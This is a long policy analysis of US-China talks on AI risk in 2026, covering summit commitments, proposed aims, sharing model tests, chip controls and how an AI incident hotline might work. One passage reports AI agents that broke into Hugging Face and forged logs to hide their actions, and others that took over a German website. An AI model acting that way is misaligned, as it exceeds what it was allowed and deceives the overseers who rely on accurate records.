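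Xinhua's account of the summit quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention guardrails or military decisions. This is compatible with Bessent's account, and Xi may have agreed to more in private than his government published. But nobody could use Xinhua's sentence to hold China to a military commitment. The understanding would also bind only the two countries' armed forces, so it would not make it harder for a criminal or terrorist group to obtain a model.

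### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. In September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced it as the "next round", which suggests a formal session like the one in New York. On 17 November, EconoTimes described the talks as still to come. But Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session.

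The governments may have held an exchange quietly, or they may count the presidents' conversation as one. The second possibility would fit both September texts, but it would also mean that testing experts had probably not yet compared their methods. The presidents had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss and would have had little time for testing methods.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, that meeting will probably have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce, which BigGo Finance says expires in January. Neither outlet mentions a planned decision on AI. A wider G20 agreement on AI is unlikely, because the United States is the host and has urged the other members to take a hands-off approach to regulating it. The action plan agreed in Shenzhen could give the AI dialogue a timetable,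 but the governments have not said whether the plan will cover AI.

### What became of the aim of May

Washington's stated purpose changed over these six months. In May, Bessent wanted to keep models from non-state actors. By early September, American officials reportedly wanted to monitor attacks made with them. The September texts refer only to "risks" and "incidents", and by November the officials' public remarks were about testing, human control and military decisions. "Risks" could still include a gang's use of a model, and "incidents" could include a large attack, but neither government has promised to discuss the early aim.

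Events during the summer may explain part of the change. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models, according to The Jerusalem Post. The agents forged logs to hide what they had done, and no criminal had sent them. Another group of agents built on OpenAI models had taken over a German website in the spring. After such cases, a government would want a quick way to tell its rival that an attack was an accident, and an incident channel suits that purpose better than a rule about who may use a model.

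The May aim of keeping models from criminals would also have been harder to put in writing, because it would have required both governments to restrict their own companies. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Beijing would have had to consider what a promise to keep models from criminals meant for the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. Both governments could agree to exchange views without resolving these issues.

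The two governments still cooperate against some crime. On its September list, just before the AI dialogue, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that the two countries' police had jointly solved several drug cases and arrested dozens of suspects. In Shenzhen, Xi said that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had also produced results, though he gave no figures. A campaign against AI-assisted gangs would need the same agencies and the same kind of work. As of November, the governments had not publicly connected that work to the AI dialogue.

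The table sorts the year's commitments and claims by who has stated them.

| Commitment or claim | When | Who stated it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | September | Both governments | Which agencies take part |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents | September | Both governments | What counts as an incident, and who staffs the channel |
| Hold the next exchange in November | September | Both governments, in slightly different words | Whether a separate session took place |
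| Keep AI under human control | November | Both governments, in separate remarks | How either could check |
| Keep AI models from non-state actors | May | United States (Bessent) | Whether it is still an aim of the talks |
| Call the technology "super intelligence" | September | United States (White House) | Chinese texts still use "AI" |
| Exchange methods of testing models before release | November | United States (Bessent) | Whether any exchange has begun |
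| Have "minimum guardrails" | November | United States (Trump) | What they would be |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | November | United States (Bessent) | Whether it covers all decisions or only major operations |
| Ask AI companies to police themselves and share information | September | Only reported, from one anonymous source | Whether Washington formally proposed it |
| Signed AI safety pact | May | Only reported, by several websites | Contradicted by reports from the time |

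## What the talks could aim for, and what stands in the way

Washington and Beijing have promised to "exchange views" on AI's risks and benefits, which leaves the agenda almost entirely open. Some analysts want the two governments to exchange technical methods without either side making commitments. Others want them to agree on red lines and manage crises together, or to negotiate limits on the models themselves. Whichever aim they chose, the governments could also work directly against attackers through their police and their AI companies.

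| Aim | Advocates | What the governments would do | Effect on criminals and terrorists | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods | MacCarthy and Schonander; Matt Sheehan; Christina Knight and Scott Singer | Compare tests and safeguards, then decide separately | Indirect, through safer releases | Either side can ignore what it learns |
| Crisis management | Paul Triolo | Agree on red lines and on what to do when someone crosses one | Could commit each government to act against groups on its territory | Proving who carried out an attack |
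| Negotiated limits | Chris McGuire | Accept constraints on their companies' models | Could limit what such groups can obtain | Checking compliance, and China's fear of being held behind |
| Joint work against attackers | Craig Mundie and, reportedly, US officials | Share warnings and plan arrests | Reaches gangs already at work | Distrust, and gangs that a state protects |

### Comparing methods without bargaining

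MacCarthy and Schonander describe the most modest design. Experts from agencies in both countries would meet often and show each other how they test models for a short list of dangers. The suggested list covers help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. The experts would also compare safeguards, but neither government would offer or ask for concessions. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls this "parallel" action, because each side adopts a measure only if it thinks it worthwhile on its own. Knight and Singer, both AI researchers, likewise propose two topics: a shared understanding of the risks and the best ways to reduce them.

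An example with invented numbers shows what such an exchange could change. Suppose each government loses 3 units of sales and influence if it restricts its companies' most dangerous models, and each avoids 4 units of harm if both restrict and 2 if only one does. Each would gain 1 unit if both restricted, but 2 if only its rival did. Parallel action cannot solve this problem, because neither side promises anything.

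Now suppose the shared tests convince both governments that the models are twice as dangerous as they had thought. The harm avoided rises to 8 units if both restrict and 4 if one does, so each government gains by restricting whether or not the other does. Tests could also show that a danger is smaller than a government feared, in which case the exchange would lead to less restraint.

The design of the talks depends on who attends. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. Triolo, an industry analyst, replied that such political authority helps only if both sides also bring "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". Even the right experts could influence only what companies release next, and could do nothing about a gang that has already downloaded a model.

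### How far the tests already match

Chinese and American testers already use some of the same tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of 13 models available by the end of January 2026, eight of them Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The laboratory used Cybench for short hacking tasks, the same challenge set that Murray and colleagues used in their risk model. The models solved easy and moderately hard challenges quickly but failed those that needed long planning or difficult analysis of a program. They seldom recovered from an error, so they tended to succeed at the first try or not at all.

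That finding soon went out of date, because Mythos Preview had a nearly perfect score on Cybench by June. The two sides would therefore have to keep replacing any test they shared.

The laboratory has its own benchmark for complete attacks, PACEbench, which it has expanded to 32 practice environments. Liu and colleagues argue that such tests should also examine how an agent copes with defences. AISI's simulated networks contain no defenders, so Western testers might learn something from this approach. The laboratory also set AI attackers against AI defenders in repeated rounds and found that this raised the success rate of repairs. Maintainers already have far more reported flaws than they can fix, so it would be more useful to exchange better ways to repair software than better ways to find flaws.

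The two sides sometimes use the same word for different things. Liu and colleagues treat an agent's score on capture-the-flag challenges as a measure of "uplift", while in RAND's trial uplift was the difference between people who had a model and people who did not. Officials who compared uplift figures without noticing this could think they disagreed about the danger when they had measured different things. An early meeting could settle the definitions.

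American and Chinese testers are less evenly matched in their access to each other's models than in their methods. American testers can download most Chinese models, but Chinese testers can use the leading American ones only on terms set by the companies that make them. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. American officials would therefore probably come to the talks knowing more about Chinese models than Chinese officials knew about American ones.

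Some details would be too sensitive to exchange. A full account of how testers get the best performance out of a model would help an attacker do the same, and a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model on the answers. A sensible division might look like this:

| Part of the test | What the two sides could exchange | What each would probably keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Types of task, and how long a human expert needs for each | Most of the tasks themselves, and all the answers |
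| Conditions | Number of attempts, token limit, whether there were defenders | The instructions and tools that get the most out of a model |
| Results | Success rates, with margins of error | Working exploits, and flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Safeguards | Share of harmful requests blocked | How the filters work and what gets past them |
| Monitoring | Kinds of misuse that lead to a ban | The signs that give an attacker away |

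Sharing the less sensitive details of tests, such as the token limit, would still be valuable. In AISI's tests, models were still improving at 100 million tokens, so a score means little to another tester who does not know the limit.

### Red lines and crises

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Triolo wants a "crisis management mechanism" in which the US and Chinese governments would define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biological threats, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models, and the use of models by non-state groups. In DigiChina's collection of specialists' views on the May summit, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, he argues that Mythos is a reason for crisis channels and defensive cooperation, not only for more export controls. He also wants Washington to consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella"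 for defensive uses of such models.

Gangs would not sign an agreement between governments, so a red line on non-state use would have to be a promise about what governments do. For instance, each could promise to investigate, within a fixed time, any group on its territory that the other reports for using AI to attack a hospital or a power grid. In 2021 Biden gave Moscow a list of 16 sectors that should be off limits to attack, but the list did not commit Russia to act against a gang that attacked one of them. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, suggests agreeing on which civilian infrastructure is off limits and on what each side does when an autonomous system acts without either government's orders.

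Red lines on terrorism would also require some agreement about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, while China continued to treat it as a serious threat. The governments could avoid this dispute by listing forbidden acts instead of groups.

MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines are too much to expect from the next phase of talks and should wait until the two sides have built some trust. Triolo thinks there is less time, and said of the September talks that it was "now or never", according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. His argument has some force, because a serious attack could happen before the two sides build that trust. But a red line does little if neither side can prove who crossed it, and proof is harder to get when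 criminals and states both use Artex.

The two governments also mean different things by "strategic stability", a phrase both use to describe their relationship. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, explains that in Washington it often means reducing the risks between rival powers. To Beijing it also means keeping competition within limits and respecting China's "core interests", above all Taiwan. If a crisis agreement relied on that phrase, the first crisis could turn into an argument about Taiwan. A list of protected targets would make this less likely.

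### Limits on the models themselves

McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has the most ambitious aim of the three. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants agreements that would probably limit China's AI development to some extent and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities too. He also wants tighter controls on exports to China, handled outside the talks, to keep the American lead as large as possible.

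A binding agreement could solve the problem that parallel action cannot, because each government would restrict its companies on condition that the other did the same. The restriction might be an agreed test before release, or a delay in publishing a model's weights. A binding agreement is also the only one of the three aims that would directly affect which models a gang could get.

Talks are difficult because Beijing would be accepting limits from a government that openly intends to stay ahead. China Books Review doubts that a credible conversation about control is possible until China has models as capable as America's. But Chinese companies publish most of their models, so if talks wait until then, criminals might be able to download equally capable models too.

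Washington has its own objections. The Next Web notes that it asked the G20 to write no AI rules at all, less than a week before reports that it would propose cooperation to Beijing. The Next Web sees no contradiction, since a voluntary channel is not a set of rules. McGuire's constraints would be much closer to a set of rules.

### Working against the same attackers

The reported American proposal that AI companies share information on attacks would have a more immediate effect. The Next Web reports that Mundie has since proposed a more specific version, in which a joint framework would monitor AI agents in real time and prevent attacks. He speaks only for himself, but he co-chairs unofficial talks that both governments have relied on.

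Suppose there are four AI companies, two in each country, and an attacker uses one company's models at a time. Each company has a 40% chance of catching the attacker in any month of use, and an attacker who is caught moves to the next company. On average, the attacker lasts 2.5 months at each company and ten months in all. If companies in the same country share their bans, the total falls to five months, and if all four share them, it falls to 2.5. An attacker banned by all four can still download a model, so the benefit of sharing bans depends on how much better the companies' hosted models are than downloadable ones.

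Khalid wants both governments to write rules on what companies must detect, record and report, rather than leave this to the companies' goodwill. He points out that the spies Anthropic caught in 2025 used an American model through an ordinary commercial service, and that the company detected them without the help of an export rule.

Police could also plan jointly against a few named gangs that steal from people in both countries. They would combine what they know about the gangs' members, servers and money, then make arrests and seizures at the same time so that suspects could not flee or move their funds. They already work together on drugs and telephone fraud, and could build on that. The dispute over Chen Zhi suggests that they should agree beforehand who will prosecute and who will keep the seized money.

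China's leaders may feel less urgency about this threat than Washington does. American delegates recently warned senior Chinese officials not to count on the Great Firewall, the system China uses to control what people see online. Someone familiar with the talks told Nikkei that China's leaders seemed "overly confident" in it, according to The Next Web. An attacker inside China who runs a downloaded model would not need to cross the firewall.

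### Secret flaws and government hackers

Each government's hackers break into the other's networks, and AI helps them do it. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure but did not claim that anyone had used them against China. Khalid cites the National Security Agency's work with Mythos and concludes that China will not give up abilities that the United States is already using.

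Both governments also want to learn of vulnerabilities early. American agencies decide case by case whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for their own use. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. If an American lab told a Chinese company about an unpatched flaw in its product, the Chinese government would therefore soon learn of it too.

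Negotiators can leave espionage and unrepaired flaws out of the talks, as they left ordinary espionage out of the 2015 promise. AI may also make flaws less worth keeping secret, because other people find them sooner. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw in a given month rises from 5% to 30%, the average time it stays secret falls from 20 months to just over three. An agency then has less reason to prevent a repair, although it may also use the flaw sooner.

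### Checking what a laboratory does

Neither government can easily see what the other's laboratories are training or how well they guard their models. China Books Review proposed a bargain in which each country would show restraint when its models were ahead, but the proposal includes no way to check that either had done so. A company could submit one model for an agreed test while using a stronger one internally.

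Some promises would be easier to check than others. Everyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights, and anyone with an account can test whether a hosted model refuses a harmful request. Nobody outside the company can check a promise about unreleased models in the same way. The governments could therefore begin with promises about releases, which private firms could help monitor, as FireEye monitored Chinese hacking after 2015.

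Spot checks could make exchanged test results more reliable. Suppose one side reports results on 50 tasks, and ten of those results are false. If the other side reruns ten tasks at random, it has a 92% chance of including at least one false result. The side doing the checking would need access to the model and to the tasks, so each side would have to set some tasks aside for these checks. A model's success also varies from one attempt to the next, so a single mismatch would not prove dishonesty.

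Remarks by former officials show why each side may hesitate to open up. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the retired American diplomat Jeannette Chu says dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI. Without it, she argues, the United States would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. Both sides would risk less by exchanging written material they had reviewed in advance.

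### The distillation charge

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese firms of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the charge as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The state-run China Daily carried the ministry's reply the next day in *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng were due to discuss AI less than two weeks later.

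Khalid considers distillation the subject most likely to spoil the talks. He also doubts the earlier accusation that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Fable returned to the public on 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Khalid quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who said there was too little time between the two releases to collect Fable's answers and train so large a model on them. Moonshot credits its own design, and Khalid writes that the Trump administration has published no proof.

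The dates weaken the claim about Fable, though Fable had also been available for three days in June. They have no bearing on copying from older models or on the other firms in the September advisory. An outsider cannot settle the matter from what either government has published.

The talks do not need to settle whether a model's maker copied anything, because criminals can use a published model either way. The two governments may share an interest in preventing theft. Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* that Chinese officials were considering a law to protect the country's own models and had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access. An agreement against stealing model weights would be easier to reach than one on distillation, where the copier may be a paying customer who has broken the terms of service.

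### Chips and the fear of falling behind

A new American rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to run chips they could not import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

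Before Xi's September visit to the White House, The Next Web reported that Beijing wanted to use his meeting with Trump to reopen the controls on high-end chips. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chips out of the AI talks. That is possible in principle, since a gang's use of AI has little to do with who makes the chips, but it may be hard in practice. According to Liu's account of the May summit, the new trade board seemed to leave out advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls, so Chinese officials have good reason to raise chips wherever AI comes up.

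Washington also cannot be sure that it would gain much by easing the controls. In December 2025 it allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. Khalid reports that Beijing then told customs officers not to admit the chips, and he argues that China had stopped needing them. Moonshot's reported worry suggests otherwise, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina that leading Chinese firms want the computing power, while security officials distrust American chips. An offer of chips might therefore appeal to the companies but fail to persuade the government.

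Each side also fears that the talks will help the other win. Amodei has called on the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, and China's foreign ministry responded angrily (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private worry in Beijing about a closed American model that China cannot use. Lee explains that American firms could develop powerful hacking tools and deny them to China while Chinese telecoms and transport systems remained exposed.

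American officials worry that even technical talks could give away part of their lead. Sharing a method for getting more out of a model might do that, but sharing a test's margin of error or the type of task it uses hardly would. Leaving China far behind is also risky, because the further behind Beijing thinks it is, the stronger its reasons for sabotage, as China Books Review argues. Giving China limited help with defence could make Americans safer too.

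### Gangs in third countries

Many gangs operate from countries where neither the United States nor China can make arrests. Some are state proxies whose sponsors don't want them stopped. Russia tolerated ransomware gangs while it found them useful, and the US government says the group that attacked the Aliquippa water authority has ties to Iran.

The two governments could begin with gangs that neither they nor a friendly state protects. Beijing has influence in some of the countries that harbour scam centres, and Cambodia sent Chen Zhi to China. But if the two governments drew up a joint list of gangs and each could veto names, a veto would suggest that the government using it was protecting that gang. A government that wanted to hide such a link might prefer to have no list. Police could avoid some of this problem by privately proposing one case at a time.

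Methods that work against profit-seeking gangs may not work against state proxies. Threats and sanctions against the sponsoring state may work better, but Beijing is unlikely to join in threats against Moscow or Tehran over attacks on Americans.

### Companies outside the room

Companies control most of what the governments would discuss. They run many of the tests, hold the records of misuse and decide when to publish a model. But the officials named in accounts of the New York talks came from finance and trade.

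Including the companies would not necessarily make agreement easier. Triolo told Nikkei that the leading American laboratories take a harder line on China than other firms in the American industry do. Chinese officials may also resist American companies' ideas of safety. In August, Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported such a dispute. The Next Web quotes a blog affiliated with China's state broadcaster calling for a "scientific definition" of model safety instead of one "unilaterally imposed by a single country or company". Exchanging test methods could help produce such a definition.

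Governments could add company engineers to their delegations as non-voting advisers. Officials would also need to know which promises their companies could keep. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests that each side name the responsible departments and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts.

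### A flaw in everyone's cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and lets a computer check whom it is dealing with. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so operators have to switch to different algorithms because repairing a single program will not remove them. The companies recommend post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers and which do not share the weaknesses.

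The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December American agencies warned the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). Beijing Daily reported the American warning the next day (*美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解*, 2026). Washington has not said publicly whether it warned the Chinese government.

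A government that learns of such a flaw could reveal three things: that the flaw exists and what to do about it, which algorithms have it, and how to exploit it. Washington made the first public, so anyone can start moving to safer algorithms, but operators cannot tell which systems to change first.

The silence also encouraged rumours. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Many people also confused the discovery with a separate paper in which Anthropic described theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, reports that the price of bitcoin fell.

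The case for telling Beijing which algorithms are affected is that Chinese banks and their foreign customers may depend on them. China has its own national standards, but one of them, SM2, uses elliptic curves, as some of the most widely used international standards do. If the flaw is in the mathematics they share, Chinese systems may be exposed too.

The argument against this is that the names would show Chinese intelligence where to look. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of unlocking it later. American spies may also be content for China's systems to stay weak a little longer.

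Criminals hardly affect this calculation. The British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect them to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". A flaw can therefore endanger everyone without giving the two governments a common enemy, because each fears an attack by the other most. If a ransomware gang could use the flaw, each government would have more to gain from warning the other.

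Secrecy may not last. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and Chinese researchers now know there is something to find. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, but Britain gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

The two governments could agree on a rule before the next such discovery. A government that learned of a flaw in a standard both countries use would tell the other which standard was affected and what should replace it, at the same time as it told operators outside government. It would keep the method of attack secret. In December 2026 this rule would have required more of Washington than of Beijing, but a Chinese laboratory could find the next flaw.

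## How an incident channel would have to work

A government's warning to its rival is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The first hours of a cyberattack are confusing even for the victim, because an accident, a robbery by a gang and an operation by a foreign state can all set off the same alarms. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several such accidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

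Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents but did not say how it would work. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche cites Cold War crisis contacts as an example. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

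### The record of earlier lines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next year the two governments opened a direct text link, the Washington-Moscow hotline. It helped most when a leader wanted to explain a military move before the other side misread it. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. Carter received this answer quickly but did not believe it.

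The nuclear risk reduction centres, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987, handle more routine business. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes a secure, round-the-clock link that carries short, formatted messages about arms control treaties. Many are ordinary notices, such as advance notice of a missile test. The centres have worked well because the treaties specify what each side must report, so a duty officer can send a notice without asking a minister. Regular traffic also shows both sides that the link works.

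In 2013 the two governments extended this system to cyber incidents. Their technical teams would exchange information about malicious software, the nuclear centres would pass on urgent questions about attacks, and senior officials would have a telephone line for crises. The working group that supported these measures stopped meeting after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, and received a noncommittal reply. American intelligence agencies had already concluded that the Russian leadership was behind the hacking, so the link could do little more than deliver a clear warning to the government responsible.

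China's record is worse. The American and Chinese leaders have had a direct line since 1998 and their militaries since 2008, but Chinese officials have several times declined to talk during a crisis:

- In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for a week.
- In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in authority.
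- In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Better equipment would not have helped in any of these cases. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Americans until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which "may take days if not longer" (quoted in AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Refusing a call can also be a way to protest.

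Chinese officers have answered American calls in other circumstances. Responsible Statecraft's *Were the US and China really on the brink of war* (2021) relays a report that General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to calm fears of an American attack. Milley had known the other general for years, and he was reassuring China rather than asking it to explain itself.

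### What to report

Officials have settled very little of the new channel's design in public.

| Decision | What officials have said publicly |
|---|---|
| What to report | "AI incidents", which neither government has defined |
| Who answers | No office named |
| How fast | Promptly, according to Bessent, with no deadline |
| What a message contains | Nothing |
| How the receiver knows it is genuine | Nothing |
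| What the receiver owes in return | Nothing |

*Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) paraphrases Bessent's November speech as describing a channel through which either nation could alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models". This suits an accident inside a laboratory, but it works badly for crime. If a gang attacks American companies with a downloaded Chinese model, Beijing would have to send the alert, although it may know nothing about the attack. It would be better to require whichever government discovers the incident to warn the other.

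It is also unclear whether the channel would cover crime. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Christian Ruhl, posting as christian.r, 2024) gives two examples of when the governments might need such a line. In one, an American military drone malfunctions in the South China Sea. In the other, an AI system from a third country starts trying to reach critical infrastructure. Neither involves a criminal. However, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a Chinese account of the September summit saying that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". An American negotiator who wanted the channel to cover gangs could start from that phrase.

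The governments also need a threshold for which incidents to report. A line that carried every AI-assisted break-in would soon be useless, since Japan alone received about 52 reports of unauthorised access a day in October. Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the Moscow hotline fits only part of the problem, because a few states hold nuclear weapons in known places under a chain of command, while most AI risk is far more widely spread. Disease reporting offers a useful model for the threshold. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government must report an outbreak within 24 hours if it answers yes to at least two of four questions, including whether the outbreak is serious and whether it could spread abroad.

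Under a similar test for AI incidents, officials could ask whether an attack has disrupted hospitals, power, water or payments, whether it could cross a border, whether the other government might mistake it for a state attack, and whether an AI agent seems to be involved. If the answer to any two of these questions was yes, they would have to send the other government a message. Investigators could then report a serious attack before they knew whether AI was involved.

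### Who answers, and how fast

Yang writes that the channel is, for now, reportedly an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical body. An incident could require someone to analyse malicious software at any hour, which neither man can do. China has an obvious office for the job, since its foreign ministry's arms control department formally handles AI, while AsiaOne reports that several US agencies share responsibility for it.

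Sending a warning to the wrong office can be dangerous. Before launching a research rocket in January 1995, Norway notified Russia's foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. An AI channel would need a staffed duty office in each capital, with contacts in the police, the military and the cybersecurity agencies.

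Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. He told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two sides need only acknowledge that both are vulnerable and do not need strategic trust first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that the channel is easily achievable but asks whether the governments would use it effectively, which is a reasonable question given the unanswered calls.

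In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, call for the two capitals to talk regularly. The experience of the nuclear centres supports this view, because their officers use the link on ordinary days. For an AI channel, the equivalent could be a weekly test message and a few exercises a year.

Harjani also notes that companies have no part in the plan. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, considers such a channel pointless unless governments regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. A government knows when it is about to launch a missile, but it may learn of an AI accident only if the company reports it, and some of 2026's breaches became known months later. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared systems to report incidents,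 according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Their support may make it easier to pass a law requiring companies to report incidents.

The channel has to be fast, because some attackers using Artex have gained privileged access in less than three hours. If Chinese officials need days to agree on a position, the channel has to let them reply before they have one. The governments could approve a few standard replies in advance, such as "received, we are checking", and let a duty officer send one within half an hour. A factual answer could follow within six hours, and leaders could take longer over political questions.

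### What a message says, and whether to believe it

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. According to AsiaOne, either government could use it to explain that strange activity by one of its AI systems was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. To cover attacks by gangs, the hotline would need a fourth category, "apparently criminal".

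The government sending a message should also separate what investigators have seen from what they infer, and say whether they used AI to reach their conclusions. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. If one government sent such a claim through the channel as fact, the other could not judge how reliable it was.

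The receiver also has to know who sent the message. In November 2008, days after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a man pretending to be India's foreign minister called Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was a militant in a Pakistani prison. AI can now imitate a minister's voice, so a telephone line would be a poor choice without other checks on the caller's identity.

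Text with a digital signature is safer. The Moscow hotline used a simple form of encryption in which each side delivered tapes of random keys through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods. The same approach would suit Washington and Beijing, particularly now that some widely used cryptography has turned out to be weak. The two governments could also confirm the most serious messages through an embassy. Authentication proves only that the other government sent a message, which may still be a lie.

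### What the receiver owes

At a minimum, an agreement would require the receiving government to acknowledge every message. A more useful agreement would also require it to check whether its own agencies were involved, preserve evidence on its territory, and report back within a day, even if only to say that it could not help. Each government could still refuse to make an arrest or reveal an intelligence source.

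Sending a warning is also risky, because a rival learns which of the sender's systems are failing. The receiver could promise not to use warnings for espionage, but the sender could never check whether the receiver had kept its word. Leaving out victims' names and any unrepaired flaws would be safer than relying on such a promise.

### An invented attack on sixty hospitals

Suppose a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to run ransomware attacks on 40 American and 20 Chinese hospitals within a day. The gang rents servers in China and in Ohio. The first American hospital loses its patient records at 8 a.m. in Washington, which is 9 p.m. in Beijing. Five hours later the gang starts attacking the Chinese hospitals, one every hour. Neither government protects the gang.

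In the first version, the governments have agreed on definitions and staffed their duty offices. The messages might run as follows.

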